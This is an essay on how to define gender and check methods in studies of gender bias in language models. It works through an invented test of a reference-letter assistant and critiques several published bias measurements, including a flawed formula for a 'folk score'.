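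Interviews with small groups are a good way to find out what people object to, but they give unreliable estimates of how many people share an objection. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT, of whom nine were nonbinary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. If three of the nine had made the same complaint, the share in the wider population could be anything from about 12% to 65%.

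Small samples are a problem only for data about people, because researchers can write as many "they" sentences as a pronoun test needs. When data about people run short, researchers can recruit more members of small groups, combine several years of data, or publish a range instead of a single figure. If none of that works, they can define three categories and report that the third was too small to analyse. This is less satisfying than a result, but readers learn more from it than from a study that doesn't mention the third group.

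Exposure is the most serious of these objections. Suppose a company of 200 people publishes satisfaction scores by gender, and its two nonbinary employees average 3 out of 5. Each of them can work out the other's score. If there is only one nonbinary employee, everyone can see that person's score. In some places, a person could lose their job or be in danger just for appearing in the nonbinary row.

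Devinney and colleagues accept that making people visible and countable in data can put them at risk as well as help them, and want researchers to collect such data together with the communities concerned. They also encourage researchers to reflect on their own social position, but not necessarily to publish it, because publishing it can be dangerous for members of a minority. Weber and colleagues go further and call for ways to opt out of language technology altogether.

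These are good reasons to withhold a number or not to collect it, but they don't justify withholding a definition, which reveals nothing about any individual. Many bias tests use only invented people, so running them can't out anyone.

### Does the recommendation depend on performativity?

Devinney and colleagues favour performativity but don't consider it the only possible theory, and none of the four premises mentions it. A good way to test whether the premises still assume it is to apply the recommendation to a study that its proponents would probably dislike.

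Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot gives equally good advice about heart attacks to females and males. They define the groups by reproductive anatomy at birth and make no claim about women and men. They take the evidence from medical histories and explain that they leave out people with intersex conditions because they have too few cases. Halfway through, they compare their prompts with the definition, notice that a third of them indicate sex only with "she" or "he", and rewrite those.

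That team stated a definition based on sex, chose methods to fit it and used it to correct a mistake. The recommendation to define gender first therefore doesn't depend on the theory that gender is performative.

Devinney and colleagues would still object. They consider "male" and "female" inappropriate terms in research on language technology, and they want researchers to learn from gender studies. But these are separate recommendations with their own reasons. If anything, performativity fits poorly with the argument, because a researcher who believes that sorting people into genders helps to create those genders has reason to doubt premise 1, which takes the sorting for granted.

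### Explicitness and inclusiveness

Researchers in this literature tend to ask both that studies state what they mean by gender (explicitness) and that this meaning cover trans and nonbinary people (inclusiveness). The four premises support only explicitness. A researcher who writes "we compare *he* with *she* and draw no conclusions about other pronouns" has been explicit about the test, even though it has only two categories.

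A study can also meet one demand and do less well on the other. Tang and colleagues include eight neopronouns, but in their identity task they assign gender by pronoun without explaining why. Gaba and colleagues define "men" as cisgender men and "women" as cisgender women (people who identify with the gender assigned to them at birth), and put everyone else in a third group. This definition is explicit and includes trans people in the study, but it leaves trans women out of the group called "women", which many trans women would object to.

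Because the paper states its definition, readers can easily spot a further mismatch. The interviews group transgender and nonbinary people together, but the stories that Gaba and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write are about "a man", "a woman", "a non-binary person" or just "a person". A trans man in the combined interview group may not recognise himself in the non-binary character, whose gender is supposed to correspond to his.

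Accuracy alone doesn't require a test of gender bias to be inclusive. Testing only "he" and "she" can't show that a model has no gender bias. Adding "they" would help to correct this, but so would making a narrower claim. Kotek and colleagues found that models rarely misgendered people whom the text called "he" or "she" but often assigned a gender to people it called neither. A researcher who reported only the first finding, and said so, would still be accurate.

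The conclusion that researchers should test the other half as well also needs a moral premise, perhaps that a bias test should cover everyone the system is likely to harm. This premise is more convincing for some studies than for others. A company about to release a chatbot to the public has a duty to the whole public, but a linguist studying the history of "he" and "she" has no obvious duty to test "xe".

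The premise doesn't have to be very demanding. Return to the model that scores 95, 94 and 40, and suppose it has 10,000 users, of whom 5,000 use "he", 4,900 use "she" and 100 use "they". Each user gets one sentence about themselves. Compared with the accuracy for "he", the extra mistakes are

$$4{,}900\times 0.01=49 \text{ for "she"},\qquad 100\times 0.55=55 \text{ for "they"}$$

Someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes would have slightly more reason to investigate the 100 people than the 4,900. If the model scored 85 on "they", the extra mistakes would fall to 10, and putting those users first would need another justification, such as the view that a harm matters more when it falls repeatedly on the same few people.

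## Checking methods against the definition as a study develops

Devinney and colleagues recommend checking methods against the definition partly because doing so saved one of their own studies. In *Semi-Supervised Topic Modeling for Gender Bias Discovery in English and Swedish* (2020), they studied which words are associated with people of different genders in news articles. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. In the semi-supervised kind, researchers start a topic with a few words, such as "she" and "woman", and the program finds other words that tend to appear with them.

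The researchers wanted to cover nonbinary people as well as women and men, so they included a category for text that was gendered but not about men or women. When they compared this category with their definition, they found that it was mostly text about mixed groups, because the news articles contained little or nothing about nonbinary people. They noticed this early enough to gather a different corpus (collection of text) with enough about nonbinary people for their planned analysis.

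Counting articles would not have revealed the problem, because the category wasn't empty. A mixed group also fits the label "not men or women". Somebody had to read the articles and know what the category was supposed to contain. Reading 50 randomly chosen articles is usually enough. If none of them is about a nonbinary person, such articles probably make up less than 6% of the category (roughly 3 divided by the number read).

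One case doesn't show how often checking methods against the definition reveals a problem, but the mistake is easy to make, and the check takes an afternoon.

### A check for each stage

The news study went wrong over its data, but researchers can compare any of their decisions with the definition:

| Stage | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Who could be worse off, and how? | Ask an outsider what result would count against the worry |
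| Definition | What puts someone in a category? | Have two people sort the same difficult cases separately |
| Data | Does every category have enough examples? | Count the items in each category, then read some |
| Proxy | Does the clue show gender as the study defines it? | Compare it with self-report, then try a different clue |
| Metric | Does the score rise when the harm gets worse? | Score texts whose answer is known, and swap word lists |
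| Analysis | Do the calculations treat the categories alike? | Shuffle the gender labels, and count exclusions by category |
| Claim | Does the wording go beyond what the study tested? | Compare every word for a group of people with the categories |

In an invented example, a university careers office wants to give staff an assistant that drafts reference letters, and asks a small team to test it for gender bias first. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied this use of language models in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They asked ChatGPT for letters about two 22-year-old students, and it described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader".

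### Harm: weaker letters and wrong pronouns

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias and found that their motivations were often vague and their measurements often poorly matched to those motivations. Its recommendations led to the "bias statement", a short explanation of which system behaviour is harmful, how, and to whom. *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier et al., 2021) gives as a bad example the claim that biased embeddings can lead to biased systems and "contribute to social injustice". A better statement is that systems which treat gender as fixed and binary harm nonbinary and transgender people by excluding them.

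The team first writes, "The assistant may be biased against women." An outsider can't think of a result that would prove this wrong, so the team changes it to "The assistant may make equally qualified applicants sound less capable because of their gender, which could keep them from getting jobs. It may also use the wrong pronouns for them." The people at risk are the applicants, who may never see the letter, not the staff who use the assistant.

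Wan and colleagues support the first worry with research on letters written by people. These letters tend to describe women as "communal" (kind, helpful) and men as "agentic" (assertive, leading others), and readers generally find agentic applicants more employable. The team can therefore measure whether a letter describes the applicant as a leader. But the research compared women with men, so the team is guessing when it assumes that nonbinary applicants face the same problem.

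### Definition: ten awkward applicants

Misgendering depends on an applicant's own identity, so the team writes: "An applicant's gender is the gender they state. Our categories are woman, man and nonbinary. We do not sort applicants who state no gender."

Two team members then sort ten difficult cases separately and disagree about two of them. One applicant has stated no gender but uses "she", and another has written "trans woman". The team leaves out the first applicant, counts the second as a woman, and adds both decisions to the definition.

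### Data: how many letters are enough?

The careers office has 2,000 past requests from applicants who could describe their gender in a text box. The applicants include 1,060 women, 880 men and 40 nonbinary people, and 20 left the box blank. Whether 40 nonbinary applicants are enough depends on the size of the gap the team wants to detect.

For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

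$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the typical share of letters that describe the applicant as a leader and $d$ is the gap between the groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For a gap of 10 percentage points around a share of 50%,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times 0.5}{0.01}=392$$

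If 2% of applicants are nonbinary, a random sample needs about 19,600 requests (392 ÷ 0.02) to include 392 from nonbinary applicants. Detecting a gap half the size would take four times as many.

The figure of 19,600 is somewhat too high, because a random sample that size would also include thousands of men, and their number partly makes up for the small number of nonbinary applicants. If about half the applicants are men, around 204 nonbinary applicants would give the same power, or 10,200 requests in all. But the team has only 40 nonbinary applicants, enough to detect a gap of about 23 points or more.

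So they change the data by writing 400 fictional profiles and giving each one to the assistant three times, as a woman, a man and a nonbinary person, which produces 1,200 letters. In a study of how real applicants fare, they would instead need to recruit more people or combine several years of requests. They also have to make the profiles substantially different, because 400 small variations on five CVs would give much less information than the formula assumes.

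### Proxy: "Riley" is not a nonbinary name

The team originally planned to indicate gender by name, using "Emily", "James" and, for nonbinary applicants, "Riley". To check this plan, they run the names of past applicants through a name database and compare the results with what the applicants wrote about their gender. The database is right about nearly all the women and men. Of the 40 nonbinary applicants, it labels 21 as women, 14 as men, five as unclear and none as nonbinary.

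*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an experiment on moral dilemmas. The researchers could not find an established list of nonbinary names for some of the racial groups they studied. For white nonbinary people they used gender-neutral names, including Riley, Jordan and Quinn. But a gender-neutral name doesn't show that a person is nonbinary, and most people called Jordan are women or men. If a model treats Jordan like everyone else, it may be fair to nonbinary people, or the name may not have identified Jordan as nonbinary.

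The team therefore states each applicant's gender and pronouns in the profile, for example "Riley is nonbinary and uses *they*." This fits their definition, though it makes the test less like ordinary use, where staff might give only a name. The difference can matter a lot:

- *EduFair-Bench* (2026) tests AI tutors. Llama 3.1 8B showed very little bias when the prompt stated a student's demographic group, but a good deal when names were the only clue. GPT-5-mini was consistently less biased with names than with labels.
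- In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, most models also showed less bias when names replaced labels.
- In *It's How You Ask* (2026), signing a prompt with a woman's or a man's name had virtually no effect. Writing the prompt in a style associated with women or men changed the complexity and style of the answer.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and finds that the conclusions vary with the cue used. Wan and colleagues' example prompts contain both a name and the word "female" or "male", so nobody can tell from the resulting letters which of the two the model was responding to.

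The team decides to run the women's and men's profiles a second time with names only, and to report those results separately. Because writing style can matter too, they write all the requests in the same style. In real use, the style would be the staff member's and would have nothing to do with the applicant's gender.

The team also needs to check whether the assistant has registered the gender stated in the profile. Researchers who study robots and chatbots do a similar manipulation check by asking participants what gender they thought a character was. Seaborn and colleagues excluded 54 papers from their review for not measuring perceived gender, and included only 51. The team can do its check by giving the assistant the same profile in a separate chat and asking for the applicant's gender. If the assistant says that Riley, a nonbinary applicant, is a woman, Riley's letter is not evidence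 about how it treats people it takes to be nonbinary.

### Metric: letters whose score is known in advance

The assistant's answers about whether it agrees with sexist statements may not predict how sexist its writing is, even though asking would be the easiest test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire with items such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", and also had them write reference letters for women and men. Models that gave more sexist answers tended to write less sexist letters. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism on the questionnaire but filled women's letters with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit".

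Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions may trigger safeguards that writing a letter does not. The questionnaire was also unreliable. When they reversed the order of the answer options, one model gave the same answer only 19% of the time. They used only two genders, but their result is a good reason for the team to score the letters directly.

The team has a program that classifies whether a letter describes the applicant as a leader. To test it, they take 100 finished letters and make three copies of each that differ only in pronouns and other gendered words, so all three should get the same score. The program finds leadership in 50 of the "he" letters, 50 of the "she" letters and 38 of the "they" letters, because it often misclassifies "They led the project" as describing a group. If they had used the program unchanged, they would have found a 12-point gap even if the assistant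 treated everyone identically. They now replace names and pronouns with "the applicant" before scoring, and the program finds leadership in 50 letters of each version.

They also need a case where the score should go up. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) has one, in which a model prompted to be biased wrote career essays about women and men. The proportion of essays that matched a person with a stereotypical job was 0.740 for this model and 0.351 for one with a neutral prompt, so the score clearly responds to bias. However, the neutral model tended to apply the male stereotype to everyone. A score that counts matches between gender and stereotype can't detect this properly, because giving women the male stereotype lowers the score. The careers team avoids this problem by also publishing the share of leaders in each group, which would show if the assistant made everyone a leader.

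Word lists need a similar check. When Wan and colleagues searched for the nouns most typical of each gender's letters, they found "actor" for men and "actress" for women, among others. These words indicate a person's gender without judging the person, so a team that counted them as bias would find bias in any accurate letter. One remedy is to score the same letters with two independently compiled lists and read the letters that receive different results.

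The wording of the test can matter as much as the list of names. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank by choosing between two first names. They collected 300,000 answers and found that the models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence. The team therefore writes its request in several ways and checks that the gap doesn't come from only one of them. Age, popularity and race also affected which name the models chose, so the women's and men's names have to be similar in all three respects in the run that uses only names.

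Cases with known answers should stay out of the main score. Bolzoni and Capraro included three pairs of phrases that state the child's gender, such as "I am a clever girl", to check that models could identify it, but also counted these phrases in their main comparison. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between boyish and girlish phrases was significant with them ($p=0.034$) but not without them ($p=0.070$). They report both results, so readers can see that the significant result is fragile.

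### Analysis: shuffled labels and missing letters

Before looking at the real comparison, the team randomly shuffles the three gender labels within each profile several hundred times. The shuffled labels mean nothing, so only about 5% of the shuffles should show a significant gap. If many more do, something is wrong with the calculation.

They also count the letters they discard. Suppose the assistant failed to produce a usable letter for five of the 400 men and 60 of the 400 nonbinary applicants. The remaining letters might look equally good only because the failures are missing. Wan and colleagues kept 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from a smaller model called Alpaca after filtering out unsuccessful ones. Anyone who filters like this should publish the failure rate for each gender.

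Results also need to be compared with a sensible baseline. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 real letters for applicants to a US programme that trains anaesthetists. They removed names, converted masculine words into feminine ones, and trained models to predict each applicant's self-reported gender from the edited text. The best accuracy was 68%, slightly lower than a program would get by always guessing "male", because 69% of the letters were about men. That accuracy alone is therefore not clear evidence that the edited letters still reveal gender.

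Because of the imbalance, Alexander and colleagues emphasise macro F1, which gives women and men equal weight. Always guessing "male" would score only about 0.41 on that measure. They conclude that the models did better than chance, and that words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were clues that an applicant was a woman. They can support that conclusion with the F1 scores but not with the 68%.

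A comparison of averages can also miss what happens to individuals. Devinney and colleagues suggest that group measures suit questions about representation, while a measure of how individuals fare may be better for hiring. Suppose that, out of 400 profiles, 62 get a letter describing a leader only in the man's version and 50 only in the woman's. The average gap is 12 profiles, or 3 percentage points, but the two versions differ for 112 profiles. The team then runs the men's profiles twice and finds that 105 letters change even though the gender stays the same, so most of the 112 differences are probably random variation.

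### Claim: which applicants does the result cover?

The letters describe 51% of men, 48% of women and 39% of nonbinary applicants as leaders. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. A press officer suggests the headline "Assistant fair to women but biased against nonbinary people".

The team checks each group in that headline against what they tested. Every nonbinary applicant in the study used "they" and said so in the profile, so the result doesn't cover nonbinary people who use "she" or who don't mention their gender. For women, the gap could be anything from 4 points in their favour to 10 points against them, which is not good evidence of fairness. The team also measured only one of the many kinds of treatment that "biased" could refer to.

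Their longer version reads, "When a profile said that the applicant was nonbinary and used *they*, the assistant was less likely to describe them as a leader than an otherwise identical man. We found no clear difference between women and men, but could have missed one of up to 10 points."

The same caution applies if the supplier updates the assistant and the gap disappears. Devinney and colleagues point out that researchers who claim to have eliminated gender bias can know this only for the measures they tested. The updated assistant might still get nonbinary applicants' pronouns wrong, even if it describes them as leaders as often as other applicants.

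### When a check fails

The team changed its dataset when it had too few nonbinary applicants, its method when the scoring program handled "they" incorrectly, and its claim when the headline overstated the findings. Changing the dataset or method is usually better than narrowing the claim, because the study then produces results for the people it had left out instead of only acknowledging the omission.

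Adapting a method to fit the definition can take little work. Hannah Devinney's team worked on a Swedish tagger, a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. The tagger was bad at recognising the gender-neutral pronoun *hen*. Small changes to its vocabulary files raised its accuracy to an acceptable level, and retraining it with a few hundred added examples made it as accurate for *hen* as for gendered pronouns. The tagger also became better at working out the grammar of sentences containing *hen*.

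Sometimes neither repair is possible, for instance because official statistics have only two categories. Researchers then have to narrow the claim, and they should do so in the title and abstract, because many readers never reach the limitations section.

Researchers can also deceive themselves when they check back, because they can keep adjusting a metric until the result looks right and describe each adjustment as a correction. The team can reduce this risk by running the checks on a pilot of perhaps 60 letters and settling the method before generating the letters for the real comparison. If they find a fault later, they can publish both the original and the corrected results.

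### Do the supporting practices work?

Several practices are meant to make researchers think about definitions and harms before reviewers do. There is little direct evidence for any of them.

The 2020 workshop on gender bias required authors to write bias statements. Hardmeier and colleagues report that authors welcomed the requirement and that several received useful suggestions and reading from the reviewers who assessed the statements. The workshop planned to keep those reviewers. The organisers gathered this feedback on their own scheme, and it doesn't show whether the papers' methods improved.

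Even a good bias statement can leave gender undefined. The full example in Hardmeier and colleagues' guide explains clearly why it is harmful for a system to associate occupations with "male and female gender", but takes those two categories for granted. Devinney and colleagues notice this gap and argue that researchers who say a system harms women should also say who they mean by women.

Some researchers also publish a positionality statement, which describes how their own background may have shaped the work. Seaborn and five co-authors each wrote one. Seaborn, who identifies as gender-diverse and "gender-apathetic", believes that this helped with noticing a wider range of gender concepts in the papers under review. That is plausible, but only one person analysed each part of the data, so there is no second analysis to compare. The authors call this a major limitation. Having a second person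 analyse the same papers would have been a more direct check on bias than a positionality statement.

The people a study is about can help researchers collect data and check it. Cao and Daumé got permission from writers and worked with the communities concerned to collect texts by and about trans people. The careers team could pay a few nonbinary applicants to read the letters. These readers might notice problems that no one thought to score, such as a letter for an accounting job that praises the applicant's courage in being nonbinary.

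The SAGER guidelines ask researchers to state how they use the terms sex and gender. An explicit definition can help with awkward cases. In Bolzoni and Capraro's study, a few of the models' answers described a transgender child. Because the study defined gender as the category that the model attributed to the writer, the researchers coded a trans boy as a boy. A researcher with no definition might have coded the same answer differently on different days.

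Seaborn and colleagues' 2026 framework comes closest to a full procedure for checking methods against the definition. It requires any study of how people perceive a machine's gender to include a concept, a definition based on theory, indicators that follow from the definition, and a description of how the researchers measured those indicators. In the 51 papers they reviewed, Seaborn and colleagues found only 16 examples of theorising about gender.

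Seaborn and colleagues praise one study of robots, by Gaye Aşkın and colleagues, for connecting all four. It defines gender as masculinity and femininity, not assigned sex, and tests its materials in advance. It then asks people to rate robots on a scale from masculine to feminine, once for their own view and once for society's. Elsewhere in the review, however, Seaborn and colleagues criticise that kind of scale because it treats masculinity and femininity as opposites and can't record that a robot seems to have both. So a study can be consistent from definition to measurement and still measure gender badly.

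Seaborn and colleagues say that nobody will know how well the framework works until researchers adopt it and others compare their results. A more direct test would be to give 40 research teams the same brief, ask half of them to check their methods against their definition of gender at every stage, and have outsiders count the mismatches between the two in the finished studies.

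## Studies that begin from a stated theory of gender

Researchers who start from a theory of gender can find problems that most bias tests aren't designed to detect. A test of whether a model associates surgeons with men uses the categories "man" and "woman" without examining them. A researcher who thinks that language helps to create those categories has reason to ask whether the model treats "nonbinary" as a word for a person, or whether its output implies that everyone with a uterus is a woman. But a good theory doesn't guarantee a good measurement, and the most ambitious of these studies has a serious problem in its main formula.

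### Sex characteristics and gender words

Hafner and colleagues take three requirements for language models from Butler's theory of gender performativity: a model shouldn't equate gender with biological sex, should have a meaningful representation of every gender term, and shouldn't attach harmful stereotypes to any of them.

They tested 16 open models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measure how a model completes a sentence, not how a chatbot answers a question, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

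Each sentence about sex names one of ten characteristics, as in "The person who has testosterone is". Five are typically male (male, penis, prostate, testosterone, XY chromosomes) and five typically female (female, vagina, uterus, estrogen, XX chromosomes). Hafner's team recorded the probability of each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

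For every model, the most probable ending was always "a man" or "a woman". For the largest Llama and Mistral models, it was "a man" after all five male characteristics and "a woman" after all five female ones.

The study then uses three log-probability ratios:

- The folk score compares endings that fit the folk model, such as "a man" after "testosterone", with all the other endings.
- The context comparison keeps the ending fixed and changes the characteristic, for example from "testosterone" to "estrogen".
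- The illness comparison takes an illness such as depression and compares its probability after "The person who is nonbinary has" with its probability after "The person who is a man has".

The folk score was 0.42 for the smallest T5 model and 3.22 for Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral model with 46.7 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and score across the 16 models. On their website, Hafner and colleagues summarise this as "Model size amplifies bias".

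### A score that is high even when sex has no effect

The printed formula for the folk score adds the logarithms of the probabilities for the ten combinations that fit the folk model, subtracts those for the 60 that don't, and divides by the number of gender terms:

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\sum_{\text{10 folk}}\ln P-\sum_{\text{60 other}}\ln P\right)$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so adding ten such logarithms and subtracting 60 gives a positive number for almost any model. A model that gave every ending a probability of 1% in every sentence would make no connection between sex and gender, and its score would be 33.

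The published scores can't have come from this formula. They are all far below 33, and the models gave words such as "two-spirit" probabilities much lower than 1%, which would push the result even higher. Hafner's team presumably calculated something else, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives another version of the formula. The paper doesn't link to any code, and the record for their 2024 preprint contains only a PDF. The caption on the chart of scores gives the number of gender terms as six, but the text lists seven.

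The obvious repair is to subtract the average of the 60 logarithms from the average of the ten. This removes the imbalance, but a model can still get a high score just because "a man" is a more common phrase than "genderqueer". Suppose that in every sentence, whatever the characteristic, "a man" and "a woman" each have a probability of 0.02 and the other five endings have 0.0001. Then

$$\ln 0.02-\frac{10\ln 0.02+50\ln 0.0001}{60}\approx -3.9+8.3=4.4$$

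although sex has no effect on the model's predictions.

The table compares this case with one in which sex does matter. In the second case, "a man" and "a woman" each have a probability of 0.03 after a characteristic that matches and 0.01 after one that doesn't, and the remaining endings stay at 0.0001.

| Measure | Sex has no effect | A matching characteristic triples the probability |
|---|---|---|
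| Folk score as printed | 66 | 67 |
| Folk score with averages | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Context comparison | 0 | 1.1 |

The context comparison works because it divides the probability of a phrase in one context by the probability of the same phrase in another, so it doesn't matter how common the phrase is. In the repaired folk score, nearly all of the 4.9 comes from the rarity of the other five terms.

The same flaw could produce the correlation with size. If a larger model gave the five rarer endings 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the repaired score would rise from 4.4 to 6.3, still with no effect of sex. Larger models might well differ from smaller ones in this way, since they are trained on more text and predict it better. Hafner's team may instead have compared only "a man" with "a woman" for the published scores, in which case the frequency of the phrases would cancel out and the correlation might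 be sound. Publishing the code would show how they calculated the scores.

### What survives the problem with the folk score

The basic finding that these models connect gender with sex doesn't depend on the folk score. The largest Llama and Mistral models switched to "a woman" after "uterus", which they wouldn't have done if they simply preferred "a man". The context comparison also supports the finding, since in most cases "a man" was more likely after the male characteristic of a pair and "a woman" after the female one.

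The evidence that the connection grows with model size is weaker. Hafner and colleagues say that the context comparison for "a man" became more consistent in larger models, but they base this on charts and don't report a correlation. The larger models also tend to be newer and to have different training data, so even a sound correlation wouldn't show that size was the cause.

The connection may not be a bias, because most people with a prostate are men, and a model that has learned this has learned something true. If the figure were 99 in 100, an accurate model would give "a man" 99 times the probability of all the other possibilities combined. Hafner's team treat any folk score above zero as a sign of the folk model, but they don't say what score a good language model would have. Their stronger argument is that a chatbot set to give only its most likely answer will call everyone with a uterus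 a woman, so a trans man who has one will always get the wrong answer.

The choice of sentences also fits the theory only partly. Butler questions whether sex is any more natural a category than gender, but the test is built from two lists of sex characteristics, which are taken as given and matched in pairs. One pair is "prostate" and "uterus", and the objection to Bolukbasi's analogy between prostate and ovarian cancer applies to it too.

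Some of the "subversive" endings aren't subversive. Women's bodies produce testosterone, so "The person who has testosterone is a woman" is true of nearly every woman, yet the test treats it as contrary to the folk model. The test also makes "transgender" an alternative to "a man", although many transgender people are men. A researcher could fix both faults fairly easily by dropping the sentences about hormones and using "a transgender man" and "a transgender woman" as endings.

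### Is "genderqueer" likelier than "windscreen"?

To test whether the models recognised the rarer gender terms, Hafner's team compared them with 47 randomly chosen nouns, including "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the T5 model with 2.85 billion parameters, the five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" were all consistently less likely than the median noun. Mixtral gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than the median noun in every sentence.

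This result is striking because "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" isn't even grammatical. Hafner's team take it as a sign that the models lack meaningful embeddings for these words. That may be right, but a word can also have a low probability because it is rare. "Apartment" and "marketing", both on the list of nouns, appear in ordinary text far more often than "genderqueer".

The logic of the context comparison would separate the two explanations. In the invented figures below, "apartment" is always likelier than "genderqueer", but only "genderqueer" becomes likelier when the sentence is about a person:

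| Ending | After "The person who lives here is" | After "The building on the corner is" |
|---|---|---|
| "genderqueer" | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| "apartment" | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

A model with these probabilities has learned that "genderqueer" describes people, even though it would fail the test against random nouns. The claim that the embeddings are meaningless would be much stronger if "genderqueer" were equally unlikely in both sentences.

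### Mental illness

The illness comparison draws most heavily on the study's theory. Hafner's team connect Butler's point about punishment for getting gender "wrong" with the long history of doctors classifying gender variance as a disorder. Researchers auditing only "he" and "she" would have had no reason to make this comparison. Hafner's team used 110 illnesses, 40 mental and 70 physical, and measured how much more likely each became when the sentence mentioned a gender other than "a man".

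Mental illnesses generally rose more than physical ones when the sentence mentioned a trans or gender-diverse identity. Hafner and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but it was weaker in some models. In the largest model of each family, the difference between mental and physical illnesses was significant for this many of the five terms:

| Model | Terms with a significant difference |
|---|---|
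| RoBERTa | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 5 |
| Mixtral | 5 |
| T5 | 3 |
| Llama | 2 |

The Llama model has the most parameters of the 16, so this part of the study does not support the idea that bias grows with size.

Body dysmorphia was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. This may be partly because its name is similar to that of gender dysphoria, a different diagnosis that often comes up in text about trans people. But the similar names can't explain why other mental illnesses appeared too, including post-traumatic stress and panic disorder.

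Grammar might explain some of this pattern. "A man" is a noun phrase and "nonbinary" is an adjective, and a sentence that begins "The person who is" may be more likely to continue with a diagnosis after any adjective. The study has no sentences with adjectives unrelated to gender, such as "left-handed" or "Canadian", that would test this. Only RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same pattern for "a woman", which has the same grammar as "a man".

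Hafner's team point out that running the same model again gives the same probabilities, and conclude that even small differences are meaningful. That holds for one wording, but the study uses a single template for each question, and a different wording, such as "Someone nonbinary has been diagnosed with", could give different results.

They also warn that a medical system built on such a model might attribute a trans patient's physical symptoms to mental illness, as doctors have done with women. The warning is reasonable, but none of the tests involved a diagnosis. To check it, researchers could describe the same stomach pain to a current chatbot many times, changing only the patient's gender, and count how often the chatbot suggests anxiety instead of appendicitis.

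### How people perceive a chatbot's gender

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) apply the same theory to more recent models and add human participants. They asked 1,060 US adults to each have five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, which gave 5,264 usable conversations. Participants knew from the start that they were chatting with an AI.

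Before each chat, the researchers gave the model a number from 0 to 6 for how masculine or feminine its language should be. They gave it no examples, because they wanted to know what the model would produce on its own. Participants didn't see the number. After the chat, they rated their partner on a matching scale, where 0 meant "very masculine" and 6 "very feminine", and had to explain their choice.

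| Instruction to the model | Number given | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The ratings moved in the expected direction but covered less than half of the range. Models told to use neither masculine nor feminine language came across as slightly masculine, with an average rating of 2.73. The margin of error is only about 0.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the lean is small and the median rating was exactly 3. Fadaei and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show how a chatbot comes across with no instruction about gender, which they didn't test.

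Ratings also varied by topic. When the instruction was on the masculine side, people rated chats about sports as the most masculine and chats about relationships as the least. This difference mostly disappeared towards the feminine end. Women gave slightly more masculine ratings than men did for the middle three instructions. For "neither", the p-value was 0.047, which is weak evidence when there are several comparisons.

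Explaining their ratings in writing, participants mentioned warmth, bluntness and words such as "honey". One person rated a partner given the "very feminine" instruction as slightly masculine, saying it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Another took football as a sign of masculinity, then noted that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and didn't count how often people gave each kind of reason.

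A study that took the instruction as the chatbot's gender would have missed all of this.

### A theory of performance and a scale with two ends

The method of *A Cracked Mirror* fits attributed gender better than it fits performativity. The ratings record how observers judge a conversation, which is what a study of attributed gender needs. Performativity is about acts that people repeat for years under social pressure, but the average chat had fewer than six exchanges, and a model that follows the instruction "5" is closer to an actor playing a part.

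The theory better fits another of the study's topics, how models reproduce gender norms without having a gender identity. The instruction helps here because it contains only the words "very feminine", so the model has to fill in the details from its training. When the model calls people "sweetie" and writes "aww", this is evidence of what it has learned to associate with femininity.

The rating scale is a bigger problem because it treats masculinity and femininity as opposites, like the robot scales that Seaborn and colleagues criticised. Participants would probably choose 3 whether they found a chatbot both tough and affectionate, found it neither, or refused to judge.

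Fadaei and colleagues know about the problem. They write that no numerical scale can capture the range of human gender, and that a moderate average could hide disagreement. Suppose 40% of participants always choose 3 because they don't want to rely on stereotypes, and the rest give a "very feminine" chatbot an average of 5.1. The overall mean is

$$0.4\times 3+0.6\times 5.1=4.26$$

which is almost exactly the 4.27 they found. But the result would be the same if everyone found the chatbot moderately feminine. Two separate ratings, one for masculinity and one for femininity, with a box for "I'd rather not say", would distinguish these cases without making the survey much longer.

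The single scale also limits the model's instruction, which can specify "neither masculine nor feminine" but not both or anything else. The experiment therefore couldn't have found a nonbinary style even if the models had learned one. One nonbinary participant made a similar point by limiting an answer to "Man/Woman and ignoring Nonbinary".

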